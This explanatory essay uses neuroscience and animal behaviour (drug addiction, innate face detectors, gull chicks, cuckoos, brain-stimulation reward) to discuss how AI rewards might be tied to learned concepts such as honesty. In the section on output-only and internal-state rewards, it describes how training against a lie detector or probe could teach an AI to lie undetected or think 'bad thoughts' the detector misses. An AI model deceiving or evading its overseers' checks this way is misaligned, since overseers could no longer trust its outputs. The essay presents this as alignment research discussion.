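# What evolved drives teach about aiming AI rewards at learned concepts

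## What does it mean to aim a reward at a learned concept?

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that whatever led to high numbers becomes more likely. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function. In a program that learns to play a video game, the programmers write that rule, which may just be the points on the screen. Animals learn in a broadly similar way, with innate drives as their reward function. Pain lowers the reward for an action, and food raises it when the animal is hungry.

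Aiming a reward at a learned concept means making the reward depend on a concept that the learner forms only after the reward function is in place. Points on a screen and sugar on the tongue are easy to detect, but honesty and a friend's wellbeing have no fixed appearance, so a learner must form concepts of them before it can pursue them. Most people come to care about others, which shows that something like this can happen. AI developers face this difficulty when they want a system to care about honesty or about what its users really want.

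### Reward and learned value

A reward arrives after the event. To choose between plans, a learner needs an estimate beforehand, and many learners, the brain probably among them, build one. This estimate is the value function, a learned forecast of how much reward a situation or a plan will lead to. A common training rule compares the forecast with what then happens. If V is the forecast, r the reward just received, and γ a number slightly below one that discounts later rewards, the learner computes an error:

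δ = r + γ·V(next situation) − V(present situation)

It then shifts V for the present situation slightly in the direction of δ. Once the forecast is right, δ is zero and V stops changing. Neurons that release dopamine, a signalling chemical, seem to carry something close to this error. *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction*, a review of addiction research, reports that they respond at first to an unexpected reward and later to the cue that predicts it. Reward in this sense is not the same as pleasure. The review also describes work by Berridge and Robinson in which wanting a thing and liking it occurred separately.

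The learner has a reward function, which scores what has happened, and values, which steer what it does next. Training pulls the values towards the rewards, but the two can disagree in unfamiliar situations.

Addictive drugs are the clearest human example. They raise dopamine directly, no matter how well the brain predicts them. One leading hypothesis, described in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, is that δ therefore stays positive every time a person takes the drug, and the prediction tied to the drug's cues keeps rising. Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) observed part of this in mice in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*. The mice learned to work for either a fatty solution or an artificial reward, which was cocaine or direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons. In both groups,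 a dopamine signal appeared at the cue. The signal at delivery disappeared for the fatty solution but persisted for the artificial rewards.

The drug is therefore good by the brain's own scoring, and better than expected each time. Yet many people who have never taken it refuse it because they do not want to become addicted. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning system with AI safety in mind, uses this refusal in *Reward Function Design* (2025) as an example of conflict between reward and value. The reward function would score the drug highly, but the value function rates the plan to take it as bad. The value function determines the choice because the brain uses it to evaluate plans before acting on them. Some people also alter the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect.

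Some people do report avoiding a drug because they expect to like it and become addicted. In *Reorienting risk to resilience*, a study of street-involved young people, one participant who claimed an "extremely addictive personality" would not start injecting drugs because they expected to like it and continue. Nearly one in four cannabis abstainers in *Attitudes of Patients with Non-Psychotic Mental Disorders Towards Cannabis After Its Legalization* gave fear of addiction as a reason. Other evidence is less clear. In *Patient Perceptions Towards Reduction or Avoidance of Opioids*, Patel, Young Shing and colleagues (2025) surveyed 190 people who had had a hip or knee replacement or were waiting for one. Of those who answered, 43% named addiction as the harm of opioids that worried them most, and 40% would have been willing to do without opioids after surgery. But that willingness was associated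 with general beliefs about side effects and about how well other painkillers work, so the 40% can't be treated as the share who would refuse opioids for fear of addiction. One participant in *In Their Own Words*, a study of opioids in Appalachia, tears up opioid prescriptions to avoid becoming "a slave to a drug", but had also disliked how the pills felt, so reward and value may have agreed in that case.

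The example also has a limit once addiction is under way. Holton and Berridge (2014) describe a desire that persists even in people who know they will lose family and work by acting on it, and who no longer enjoy the drug. The value function stays independent mainly while the learner has foreseen the reward but not yet received it.

In a 2022 essay on his site, TurnTrout, Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, considered why learning does not eventually lead everyone to the drug. Some theorems guarantee that a learner converges on the behaviour with the highest reward, even if the reward is a drug on the far side of the world. These theorems in effect assume that the learner tries everything, but a real agent does not, and it would soon die if it did.

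Turner drew a larger conclusion from this. When a person eats pizza with friends, the taste releases reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that the shop is close or that the evening will be fun. Few of those thoughts are about reward. On his account, a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it bins some rubbish will likewise come to pursue tidiness and have no motive to seize the button, because thoughts about the button never led to a press. The writer Gwern disputes this, holding that a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward, as *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports. Turner has since restricted his essay to one class of algorithms, and in 2025 he conceded that a language model, which learns from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning, may already have thoughts about reward that the training can strengthen.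 The drug case needs only the weaker claim that a learner's values are separate from its rewards and can conflict with them, which this dispute does not affect.

### Learned concepts and probes

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights and passes on a result, its activation. Nobody assigns a unit to "tree" or "honest", but as training adjusts the weights over millions of examples, inputs about trees come to produce a characteristic pattern of activations, often spread over many units. That pattern serves as the network's concept of a tree. Byrnes and Turner similarly picture the human cortex as a network that starts out largely blank and learns concepts during life. This is an assumption, and researchers disagree about how much of the cortex's content is innate.

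A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from these activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on labeled examples, such as passages in which a speaker is honest and passages in which the speaker lies, and records the activations for each. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by its own multiplier, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability. For example, if a layer has three units with activations 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4, and the probe's multipliers are 1, 0 and 2, the total is 0.9 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.7. The sigmoid function, which is the usual choice, converts this into a probability of about 0.85 for "honest". The researcher adjusts the multipliers until the probabilities match the labels, then tests the probe on new cases.

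*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) uses a wider definition, which covers anything that takes in activations and outputs numbers, even a team of researchers who stop the network at every step and study it for a week before writing down a score. Any such method is limited by the examples it learned from. If all the dishonest passages in a probe's training data were also long, the probe could score well by detecting length, and nothing in its training would reveal the mistake.

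### The pointing problem

A reward function exists before learning starts, but a learned concept emerges only during learning, as do its form and location inside the learner. The pointing problem is how to make the reward depend on such a concept.

One case is care for other people. Ancestors who looked after their kin and allies probably left more descendants, so natural selection would favor genomes that build brains that reward the right thoughts about others. Byrnes illustrates the obstacle in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* with an acquaintance called Rita, who hurts her listener with a remark about politics that implies she thinks the listener is stupid. He attributes the hurt to an innate drive to feel liked and admired, which he places in the hypothalamus or brainstem, old structures beneath the cortex. But the listener's understanding of what Rita meant is a pattern of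 firing in the cortex, and it depends on years of learning about Rita, politics and the way people hint at things. The genome can't specify which neurons to connect to the drive, because that depends on the person's life. For the brain to learn the connection, it would need a signal that is right when someone really does think the listener is stupid. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

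The other case is a designer who wants a language model to care about honesty. In a second 2022 essay on TurnTrout, Turner gives a simpler example, a designer who wants an AI to value trees and would like to write a function that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are. That belief doesn't exist before training, and afterwards it is stored somewhere among a great many unlabelled weights. Honesty adds another difficulty, because a model may produce the same false sentence by mistake or as a lie. The sentence is a lie if it doesn't match what the model represents as true, and that representation is inside the model. Researchers at OpenAI, whom Willison (2026) quotes, propose to have a model add a "confession" to its answer and to reward the confession "solely for honesty". That makes the aim explicit, but someone or something still has to tell honest confessions from convincing but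 dishonest ones.

The designer has one advantage over the genome, because a researcher can inspect a particular network. Developers usually train a language model on text first and shape its behaviour later, in post-training. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, says in its statement of aims, *Intentional design*, that most of the model's representations have formed by then. A designer can therefore wait for a concept to appear and then fit a probe to it.

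Turner's essay, which cites Byrnes on symbol grounding and credits conversations with Quintin Pope, says that to understand the genome's position, we should consider that of people who build AI. Later that year Pope and Turner set out "shard theory", an account of human values that CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates with a smiling friend. The smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to meet the friend, until they have a lasting influence on later choices. The podcast AXRP (2023) describes the theory as a view of AI alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. According to *Shard theory*, a later assessment, critics from psychology have objected that the theory leaves out top-down influences on how the brain learns what to value. The smile is also a convenient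 example because it is visible, so a genome might plausibly supply a detector for it. A simple detector could not see Rita's low opinion of her listener. Byrnes nonetheless thinks that the genome hard-wires specific social drives and that the brain has some way to connect them to learned concepts, whereas Turner inferred that the genome cannot directly reach most such concepts.

### Output-only and internal-state rewards

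An output-only reward depends only on the learner's visible behaviour and its effects on the world. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that avoided discussing thoughts and feelings. His *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) puts almost every reward function in the technical literature in this category. For language models, the standard example is the reward model, a second network that developers train on human or AI judgements of good and bad answers. The reward model has learned concepts of its own, perhaps including honesty, but it scores only the text that the language model writes. A lie that it fails to recognise gets the same reward as the truth would have, so Byrnes expects such training to teach a capable learner to avoid getting caught.

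An internal-state reward depends at least partly on what the learner represents. In principle, it can score two identical sentences differently if deception shows in the activations behind only one of them. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* implements a reward based on a model's representations, using probes on its internal activity to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. The method is called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR).

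Basing a reward on a learner's internal state does not make it safe. One such reward found in textbooks is the curiosity bonus, which rewards a learner for encountering things it did not predict, and Byrnes thinks that curiosity makes an AI harder to align. A well-known objection is that if a detector of bad thoughts feeds the reward, training favours bad thoughts that the detector misses. Byrnes accepts this objection for straightforward training of language models.

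Byrnes's interest in the method comes from the brain. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Byrnes takes this distress to be a real negative reward signal, triggered by a pattern in the learned world-model. He argues that it isn't just a learned value left over from times when the friend was present, because a learned value fades when no reward ever confirms it. Concern for absent friends should then fade with experience, and in most people it does not.

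## How does the genome aim drives at concepts it cannot locate?

Turner and Byrnes disagree mainly about how far the genome can influence what the cortex has learned. Turner's 2022 argument rests on where concepts form in the brain. Byrnes answers that the brain can connect a drive to a concept wherever the concept forms, using small learning circuits trained by a few crude detectors.

### Turner's argument

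Turner's main example is the fear of death. A genetically specified circuit that frightens people only when they think about death would need input from the neurons that carry the concept. But children form the concept at different ages and from different experiences, so the genome faces the same problem as the designer in the tree example. Turner inferred that the genome cannot wire fear directly to thoughts of death. He extended the inference to many other thoughts, including those about seeking power, cheating on a partner, one's family and another person's higher status.

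The genome can still shape the whole adult brain indirectly, much as a training algorithm and a dataset shape a network, and it can wire reactions directly to the senses. For example, the cells that carry signals out of the retina sit in predictable places, so a hardwired circuit could take input from them, detect something like a cute face and release reward. The problem of location arises only for things that exist as learned patterns deeper in the brain.

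Turner uses the case of people blind from birth to argue that the genome doesn't find concepts by where they form in the brain. Most people's brains process edges in one region and shapes in another, and the concept of a person might form at a reliable position relative to both. But the brains of people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual place for "person" would be checking the wrong one. If the genome relied on such a circuit, they should lack whatever concern for others it supplies, but they don't.

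That is a good argument against wiring by location alone, but locations are partly predictable. In monkeys and humans, some patches of cortex respond mainly to faces. Leopold and Averbeck (2022), in *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*, report that genes seem to fix where these patches lie, although the patches work normally only after experience with faces. Byrnes allows that most people's concept of death may likewise sit in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to the millimetre. He doubts only that the match extends to individual neurons, as a hardwired connection would require.

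Turner set out his conclusion as three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

- People can overcome the problem of finding learned concepts in AI, and the genome has already overcome it in the brain.
- The genome overcame it by some means that AI designers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly reach the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

Turner believes that the genome cannot locate learned concepts. He first put the chance that he was wrong below 4%, then raised it to about 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He cut it to 3% after reading about a 1950s dispute over instinct, in which Konrad Lorenz took a chick's pecking to be innate and Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. These percentages are Turner's personal judgements and are not based on experiments.

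### Picking out a concept by examples

A circuit can find a concept without having its location specified in advance. One critic suggested that the genome could store rough impressions of a handful of trees and, once the brain has formed, connect a drive to whichever neuron responds most strongly to them. The critic thought the same method could work for death, which follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. None of these cues defines death, but together they might single out the neurons that fit best. On this view, it doesn't matter that cultures disagree about ghosts, as long as everyone's concept of death implies that a dead lion can no longer kill anyone.

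Turner objected that several of these cues are learned concepts too, and so just as hard for the genome to find. Another defender of his view pointed out that children often need an adult to tell them that death is bad and isn't a long sleep. If the aversion were hardwired, it should appear as soon as the concept does. The fear also needs no wiring of its own, because death prevents nearly everything else a person wants. The critic conceded that fear of death may well arise this way. Turner conceded that a genome could in theory contain such a search procedure, but thought it unlikely that evolution had found one that works.

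Much of this disagreement depends on whether the cues are sensory. Sights, sounds and smells enter the brain at fixed places, so a genome can specify something about them, but "illness" has no such place. When the cue is sensory, I don't see any step in the critic's proposal that Turner's argument rules out.

 

Ordinary learning can also do the search, and Byrnes's mechanism relies on this. A circuit that adjusts its connections until it predicts a cue will end up connected to whatever concept accompanies the cue, wherever that concept is.

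Another critic suggested that the cues come from inside the body. The circuits that regulate hunger, arousal and fear are far older than the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the signals they produce, so its concepts would already be tied to these circuits. The critic noted that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear chemistry. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these circuits, but he asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts. The critic's example shows that a learned concept can set off an old reaction, but which concepts do so may still depend on what the person has learned.

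### Inherited differences in values

People's values are partly heritable, and an evolutionary psychologist raised this against Pope and Turner's shard theory. Heritability is a ratio:

h² = V_G / V_P

V_P is the total variation of a trait in a population, and V_G is the part due to genetic differences. For behavioural traits, the ratio V_G/V_P tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. The critic argued that it should fall if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest. Brain-imaging studies also find genetic influence on structure throughout the brain, including the cortex.

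Byrnes expects the rise because, if people inherit somewhat different reward functions, each person will take years to find the friends, ideas and habits that suit their own. He imagines Alice, whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who never encounters them in her sheltered childhood. By adulthood she has encountered them and likes them. Byrnes admits that he does not know what sort of reward function would have this effect. He thinks that the cortex's large-scale wiring is mostly innate and that learning fills in the rest, as in an image-recognition network whose layers have a set order before it processes any pictures.

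The critic also objected more broadly that, by Turner's reasoning, the genome could not build a spine or a retina either. Pope replied that the limit applies to a hardwired circuit that has to find a particular item inside a learned model, and a spine is not learned. He also guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values.

Heritability is strong evidence against the idea that upbringing alone determines values, a view neither Turner nor Pope holds, but it reveals little about how the genes act. A heritable fondness for company could come from a circuit that somehow finds the concept of a friend, or from one that makes smiling faces a little more rewarding. Twin studies would give the same heritability estimate in both cases.

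### Innate detectors

Byrnes gives his own answer in a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he calls a sketch. He divides the brain into a part that learns, chiefly the cortex and striatum, and a part that steers, the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose logic the genome specifies. The steering part receives its own sensory input. Signals from the eyes go to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, as well as to the cortex, and sounds pass through the neighbouring inferior colliculus. Byrnes proposes that simple circuits there and nearby respond to particular patterns, such as a skittering movement.

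Byrnes thinks some of these innate detectors respond to other members of the species, by sight, sound, touch or smell. Nearly all animals treat their own kind differently from anything else when they mate, fight, feed or huddle, so he argues that some circuit must respond differently to their own kind. Such a detector need not be accurate. He has in mind something that responds to arrangements of blobs and textures of movement, and is much less accurate than a modern image classifier.

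The most direct evidence in humans comes from babies in the first hour of life. *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (Goren, Sarty and Wu, 1975) tested forty newborns, with a median age of nine minutes, by moving patterns in front of them. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a face than to follow two scrambled versions of it or a blank. Psychologists largely ignored the result, partly because other experiments had found that one-month-olds showed no interest in faces.

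In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) repeated the test with 24 healthy newborns, whose average age was 37 minutes. Morton and Johnson (1991) describe the procedure in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor while she held a white, head-shaped board about 20 centimetres from the baby's face and moved the board slowly to one side. One board had the features of a face, one had the same features scrambled, and one was blank. She shuffled the boards and saw only their identical backs, so she could not favour one. Two observers who did not know the purpose of the study then measured the babies' movements from videotape.

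The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. All the differences were statistically significant. But the difference between the scrambled face and the blank was 19 degrees, compared with only 8 between the face and the scrambled face, so much of the attraction came from having any pattern at all. In another experiment at a different maternity hospital, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues found signs that both the features and their arrangement matter.

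The same researchers then tested older babies, who sat on their mothers' laps and looked at patterns on a screen for as long as they liked. The fourteen five-week-olds showed no preference. The fifteen ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. At nineteen weeks, twelve of fifteen babies looked at the face least. The team also measured how far babies turned to keep a pattern in view. By this measure, the newborns' preference for faces faded during the second month.

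Morton and Johnson explained this odd course with two mechanisms. CONSPEC, present at birth, contains some information about the structure of a face and directs the baby's gaze. CONLERN learns what people look like and begins to influence looking at about two months, by which time the early bias has given it plenty of faces to learn from. This resembles the start of Byrnes's scheme, in which the detector also sends a training signal to another circuit. Tests of where babies look cannot show whether CONSPEC sends such a signal, and they do not show that faces are rewarding. Morton and Johnson caution that "preference" in this literature does not imply motivated interest.

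Later work mostly supports the early bias. *Face Orientation and Motion Differently Affect the Deployment of Visual Attention* cites experiments in which newborns preferred upright faces in still and moving displays, and in drawings and photographs. One laboratory, however, reported in 1999 that newborns tracked face-like patterns no further than other patterns, although they could tell the two apart in a different test. Experiments from 2002 indicated that the preference depends on a difference between the top and bottom of the pattern, so the detector may be responding to something much simpler than a face. *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, a 2015 review, likewise describes a system that is coarsely tuned at birth and narrows with experience.

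The detector's location is less certain. Leopold and Averbeck hypothesize that it is in the superior colliculus. Recordings from adult macaques give this some support, because certain neurons in that region respond very quickly to face-like patterns.

### The short-term predictor

A detector alone would explain a reaction to a spider in plain view. People also react when somebody tells them that there is a spider on their back, and no image of a spider has then reached the eye. Byrnes attributes this to a short-term predictor, a circuit that receives activity from the cortex as its input and learns to anticipate the detector's signal. In its simplest form, the predictor computes

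p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is the activity of one input from the cortex and each w is the strength of its connection. When the detector delivers its signal s, every connection changes by

Δw = η(s − p)x

where η is the learning rate. Suppose one input happens to carry the concept of a spider, with x = 1 when the person is thinking of spiders, and suppose η is 0.2. The connection starts at zero. The first sighting, with s = 1, raises it to 0.2, the next to 0.36, and after ten it is about 0.89. From then on, any thought of a spider produces a strong output, whatever put the thought there. The genome never had to specify which input carried the concept. It specified the detector, the predictor and the wiring between them, and the correlation did the rest.

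A reader asked Byrnes why a person who sees a spider land on an exercise bike in a dark basement doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes, since the inputs for the bike, the basement and the darkness are active too. Byrnes replied that the detector also forces attention onto the spider, so the cortex is mostly occupied with it at the moment of learning. He also accepts that the person probably does become very slightly wary of exercise bikes, but the effect is too weak to notice and disappears after a few encounters with bikes where nothing happens. If spiders kept jumping out of exercise bikes, the wariness would grow.

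Byrnes's account needs one more step, in which the steering part treats the predictor's output much as it treats the detector's signal, so that the thought of a spider can itself produce fear and negative reward. Without this step, a person would have only a learned forecast, the value function of the previous section. Suppose a man with only this forecast watches a spider run under his bed. If only the sight of a spider produced negative reward, the spider would cause none that night as long as it stayed out of view. The man might lie awake at first because his value function forecasts trouble, but every uneventful minute would correct the forecast upwards. Hunting for the spider would be the worst thing he could do, since it would bring the spider into sight.

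People who suspect there is a spider in the bedroom hunt for it or sleep in another room. That makes sense if suspicion is unpleasant in its own right, because getting rid of the spider then brings relief, and the brain can learn to repeat whatever led to it. The reward itself therefore has to respond to the thought of a spider as well as the sight of one, though Byrnes notes that a sighting still tends to cause a stronger reaction. The example is not decisive, because a slowly fading forecast would produce much the same behavior over a single night. Concern for a friend who has been away for years is harder to explain that way.

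It is standard neuroscience that animals learn to fear a neutral cue after it has preceded something painful, and that the amygdala is central to this learning. An innate fear of spiders is more doubtful. One commenter on Turner's essay noted that research has moved towards the view that people are born with a tendency to pay attention to spider-like and snake-like shapes, and acquire the fear more easily as a result. The predictor would work much the same with a detector that only drew attention to these shapes, as long as something else supplied the unpleasantness. Byrnes's claim that dedicated predictors let the steering part respond to learned social concepts is a hypothesis. He is confident about the detectors and predictors in general, but says he is less confident about the social drives he builds from them.

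### When the predictor learns

The learning rule above weakens the connection each time the person thinks about spiders with none in view, because x is 1 and s is 0. With η at 0.2, ten such thoughts would cut the connection from 0.89 to about 0.10, so a person could lose a fear of spiders just by thinking about them for an afternoon. The problem would be worse for learned responses to other people, since everybody spends much of the day thinking about someone who isn't in the room.

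The remedy is to let the predictor respond all the time but learn only some of the time. For a predictor of "a person is here", the learning rate η would be above zero while someone sees, hears or touches a real person, and zero while they only remember or imagine one. The predictor would also have to learn a little from scenes that clearly contain nobody, or it would come to respond to everything.

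Byrnes works out the details for a person's own feelings. The cortex has learned concepts of excitement, pain and pleasure, and the steering part has direct information about the body's state. A predictor can learn which concepts go with which states, as long as it learns only while the person is attending to their own body. When someone is absorbed in a novel about a furious hero, their concept of rage is active while their body is calm, and learning at that moment would wrongly link the two. Byrnes compares this predictor to a linear probe, since both find which unlabelled activations correlate with a known signal.

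Byrnes then applies this to other people's feelings. Suppose Zoe walks up and says hello, looking tense. The listener's innate detectors respond to her and, for a fraction of a second, shift attention from the listener's own body to Zoe. The listener's concept of stress can then become active because it fits Zoe. The predictor, trained on the listener's own stress, responds to the concept as usual. Because the person detector is also active, the steering part can register the stress as somebody else's. Byrnes derives both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward from this signal.

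Byrnes doubts the simpler theory that social intuitions come mainly from innate detectors for smiles and frowns, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. In his own proposal, the signal can carry what Zoe feels but not what she sees or thinks, a limit he thinks matches experience. If she is looking at a saxophone, the signal can't convey that, because the steering part has no variable for saxophones.

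This is the most speculative part of the mechanism. Neuroscientists have evidence that the brainstem can direct attention and change how fast other regions learn, but they do not yet have evidence for the specific switch. Byrnes mentions acetylcholine, a signalling chemical, as one candidate but says he does not know the details. He suggests starting by finding the cells that detect other members of the species, then tracing which cells they send signals to.

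### A caregiver as the teacher

Shir Atzil, Lisa Feldman Barrett and two colleagues proposed in 2018 that social animals need no inborn social machinery of this kind. Their starting point is allostasis, the continual adjustment of the body's internal state, such as its temperature and blood sugar, to meet coming needs. A newborn human cannot manage this alone. Someone else has to feed it, warm it and calm it, and each time the relief is rewarding. The caregiver's face, voice and smell reliably accompany the relief, so the infant learns to predict one from the other, and a concept that they call "mommy" forms around the association. They write it as a probability:

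P("mommy" | body, senses) ∝ P("mommy") × P(body | "mommy") × P(senses | "mommy")

The infant becomes more confident that this is its caregiver when both the feeling in its body and the sights and sounds around it match what the caregiver usually brings. More abstract social concepts and skills, such as sharing attention with another person, grow out of this one. The brain learns by shifting its expectation by a fraction of the error, much as Byrnes's predictor does, but the teaching signal is different. For Atzil and Barrett, an inborn need for food, warmth and comfort is enough, and other people become important because they meet it.

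They cite brain imaging showing that the large networks adults use for social thinking are largely missing at birth. Parts of one network do not begin to act in step until about six months. This is evidence against a fully formed social brain in the newborn cortex, but not against Byrnes's account, which places the innate parts in the brainstem and hypothalamus. They also cite experiments in which female rats born to inattentive mothers but raised by attentive ones became attentive mothers themselves. The care a pup receives evidently shapes the care it later gives. Both accounts predict this, since in both, training comes from experience.

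The newborn experiments are harder for Atzil and Barrett to explain. A 37-minute-old baby follows a face further with its eyes than a scrambled one, though it saw no faces in the womb and has had almost no care from which to link faces with relief. Atzil and Barrett could reply that a slight bias in looking is far from social knowledge, and that babies learn the rest through feeding and comfort. Morton and Johnson's CONSPEC would then only speed up the learning. This reply is reasonable, and it would leave the two sides with little disagreement about infancy.

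The two accounts differ on how much bodily relief can explain. It readily explains attachment to a parent. But hurt at the low opinion of someone like Rita, who has never fed or warmed the listener, would have to come from a long chain of later learning, and Atzil and Barrett offer hypotheses about the early steps in that learning. Byrnes's mechanism explains the hurt more directly, but it depends on a switch that nobody has yet found. Atzil and Barrett's account is also untested at its core, since they note that nobody has directly measured how caregiving affects the growth of the networks in question. They predict that infants whose needs are met sensitively will develop those networks sooner.

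## How do evolved drives miss their targets?

Both accounts of how infants learn about people start from a cue that is easy to detect, such as a face-like pattern or the relief of being fed. Both also depend on that cue occurring together with the person or the care that matters. When the two no longer occur together, the drive follows the cue. Animals' drives can miss their targets in at least four ways. An object can present the cue more strongly than the real thing does, or another organism can fake it. An electrode or a drug can trigger the reward without any cue. The surroundings can also change until the cue is no longer a good guide.

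### A stimulus stronger than the natural one

A gull chick gets food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate. The biologist Niko Tinbergen and his co-workers showed herring gull chicks false heads and bills and counted the pecks. According to *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a paper on jellyfish that summarises this work, the chicks responded more strongly to a false bill with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic one. Adult birds in similar experiments preferred to sit on a gigantic cube, although it was the wrong colour and shape for an egg. Biologists call objects like these supernormal stimuli.

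Tinbergen also worked with Konrad Lorenz on the greylag goose, which retrieves a stray egg by hooking its bill over it and drawing it back to the nest. Once a cue has set off this movement, the goose usually finishes it even if the experimenter takes the egg away halfway.

Under natural conditions the chick's rule works well. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*, a study of yellow-legged gulls, cites a close correlation between how often chicks peck and how often their parents feed them. In the same study, a few simple cues were enough to set off the pecking. The researchers put a day-old chick under a cloth until it was quiet, played three recorded calls of a returning parent, then removed the cloth and nodded a dummy head in front of the chick.

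A chick may prefer an exaggerated beak because real beaks vary only within a narrow range. Suppose their spots have a contrast between 0.4 and 0.6 on some scale, and nothing else near the nest exceeds 0.2. A detector whose response keeps rising with contrast picks out the beak every time, and so does a more elaborate one whose response peaks at 0.5. Natural selection would not favour the more elaborate detector until chicks encountered something with a contrast of, say, 0.9.

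Tinbergen's models did the chicks no lasting harm, because nobody was using them to exploit chicks in the wild. The jellyfish in the paper, however, benefits when fish make a similar mistake. In the experiment, juvenile rockfish approached its fluorescent lures strongly and aggressively. The paper interprets this as a response to a supernormal stimulus.

### Another organism exploiting the detector

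The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds. The chick throws out the hosts' eggs or young, and the hosts then feed it as their only offspring. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* reports 276 known host species.

Parent birds decide how much food to bring partly by how much begging they hear. This is normally a fair guide to the number of chicks and how hungry they are, because begging uses energy and may attract predators, and a chick that begs for more than it needs takes food from siblings who share its genes. A cuckoo chick has no siblings in the nest, so this last limit on begging doesn't apply to it. A single week-old cuckoo can call as loudly as a whole brood of its hosts' chicks, and its calls stimulate reed warbler parents about as much as a brood would.

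Some cuckoo chicks adjust their calls to suit their host. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo usually parasitizes the superb fairy-wren. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how researchers moved newly hatched chicks to the nests of a different species, the buff-rumped thornbill. Over the following days, the chicks' calls changed until they closely resembled those of young thornbills. Other cuckoos go on exploiting birds after they leave the nest. In *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*, 43% of the observed feedings came from magpies that had not raised the cuckoo they fed, even though adult birds often attack unrelated young that beg from them.

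Cuckoo chicks' begging calls don't make every species feed more. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested the calls on barn swallows in north-eastern China, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. They put a speaker near each nest and filmed how often the parents brought food during an hour each of silence, begging calls from swallow chicks, and begging calls from cuckoos raised by reed warblers. In the last of three seasons they added calls from a cuckoo raised by swallows. The number of nests ranged from 17 in the first season to 48 in the third. The researchers expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding, but males fed their young less often during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls, and females fed less during the calls of the warbler-raised cuckoos.

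This suggests that cuckoo calls suit particular hosts rather than exploiting a weakness shared by all small birds. But the cuckoo recordings played at a lower volume than the swallow ones, and the recording of a swallow-raised cuckoo came from one chick. The swallows' own begging calls didn't reliably increase feeding either, so the playback may have been a poor imitation of hungry chicks. Tian and colleagues also mention earlier work in which the calls of another parasite, the shiny cowbird, increased feeding both by a regular host and by great tits, which it does not parasitise.

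### Direct stimulation of the reward pathway

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, placed electrodes in rats' brains and connected them to a lever that let each rat send a short burst of current into its own brain. Rats with electrodes in certain places, notably the septal area near the midline of the forebrain, pressed the lever repeatedly with no food or other reward. In later experiments, hungry rats had a short period each day in which they could press for either food or current. Some chose the current so often that they starved.

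The electrode bypasses the detector. Tinbergen's model beak still had to look something like a beak, but the current would have been just as rewarding whatever the rat was looking at.

Addictive drugs act on the same system, and the persistent error signal described earlier explains why their cues become so attractive. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) treat dopamine as the brain's stand-in for value. In their account, plans and habits compete for limited attention, time and energy. Dopamine strengthens the connections behind whichever ones preceded its release, so plans that involve a drug keep gaining strength. Meanwhile, the brain becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and finds food, friends and work somewhat less appealing.

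### A cue that outlives its environment

Sweet taste begins when a molecule binds to a receptor on the tongue called T1. For most of human evolution, these molecules were usually sugars, which provide energy. Sweetness was therefore useful because it usually indicated energy, and energy helped people survive, but modern food has weakened both of these links.

Aspartame breaks the link between sweetness and energy. It activates the sweet taste receptor and is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so the tiny amount in a drink supplies hardly any energy. Sugar does supply energy, but that energy is less useful now that many people have more than they need. A readiness to eat sweet things and store fat was once an advantage, and it has persisted even though food is now cheap. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch.

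Experiments from Charles Zuker's laboratory at Columbia University show that the body can detect when sweetness comes without sugar. Mice given a choice between sugar water and artificially sweetened water drank similar amounts of each at first, but within about two days they were drinking almost only the sugar water. Mice that could not taste sweetness acquired the same preference, because cells in the gut respond to sugar and signal its arrival to the brain. These cells don't protect against eating too much sugar, since sugar does supply the energy they respond to.

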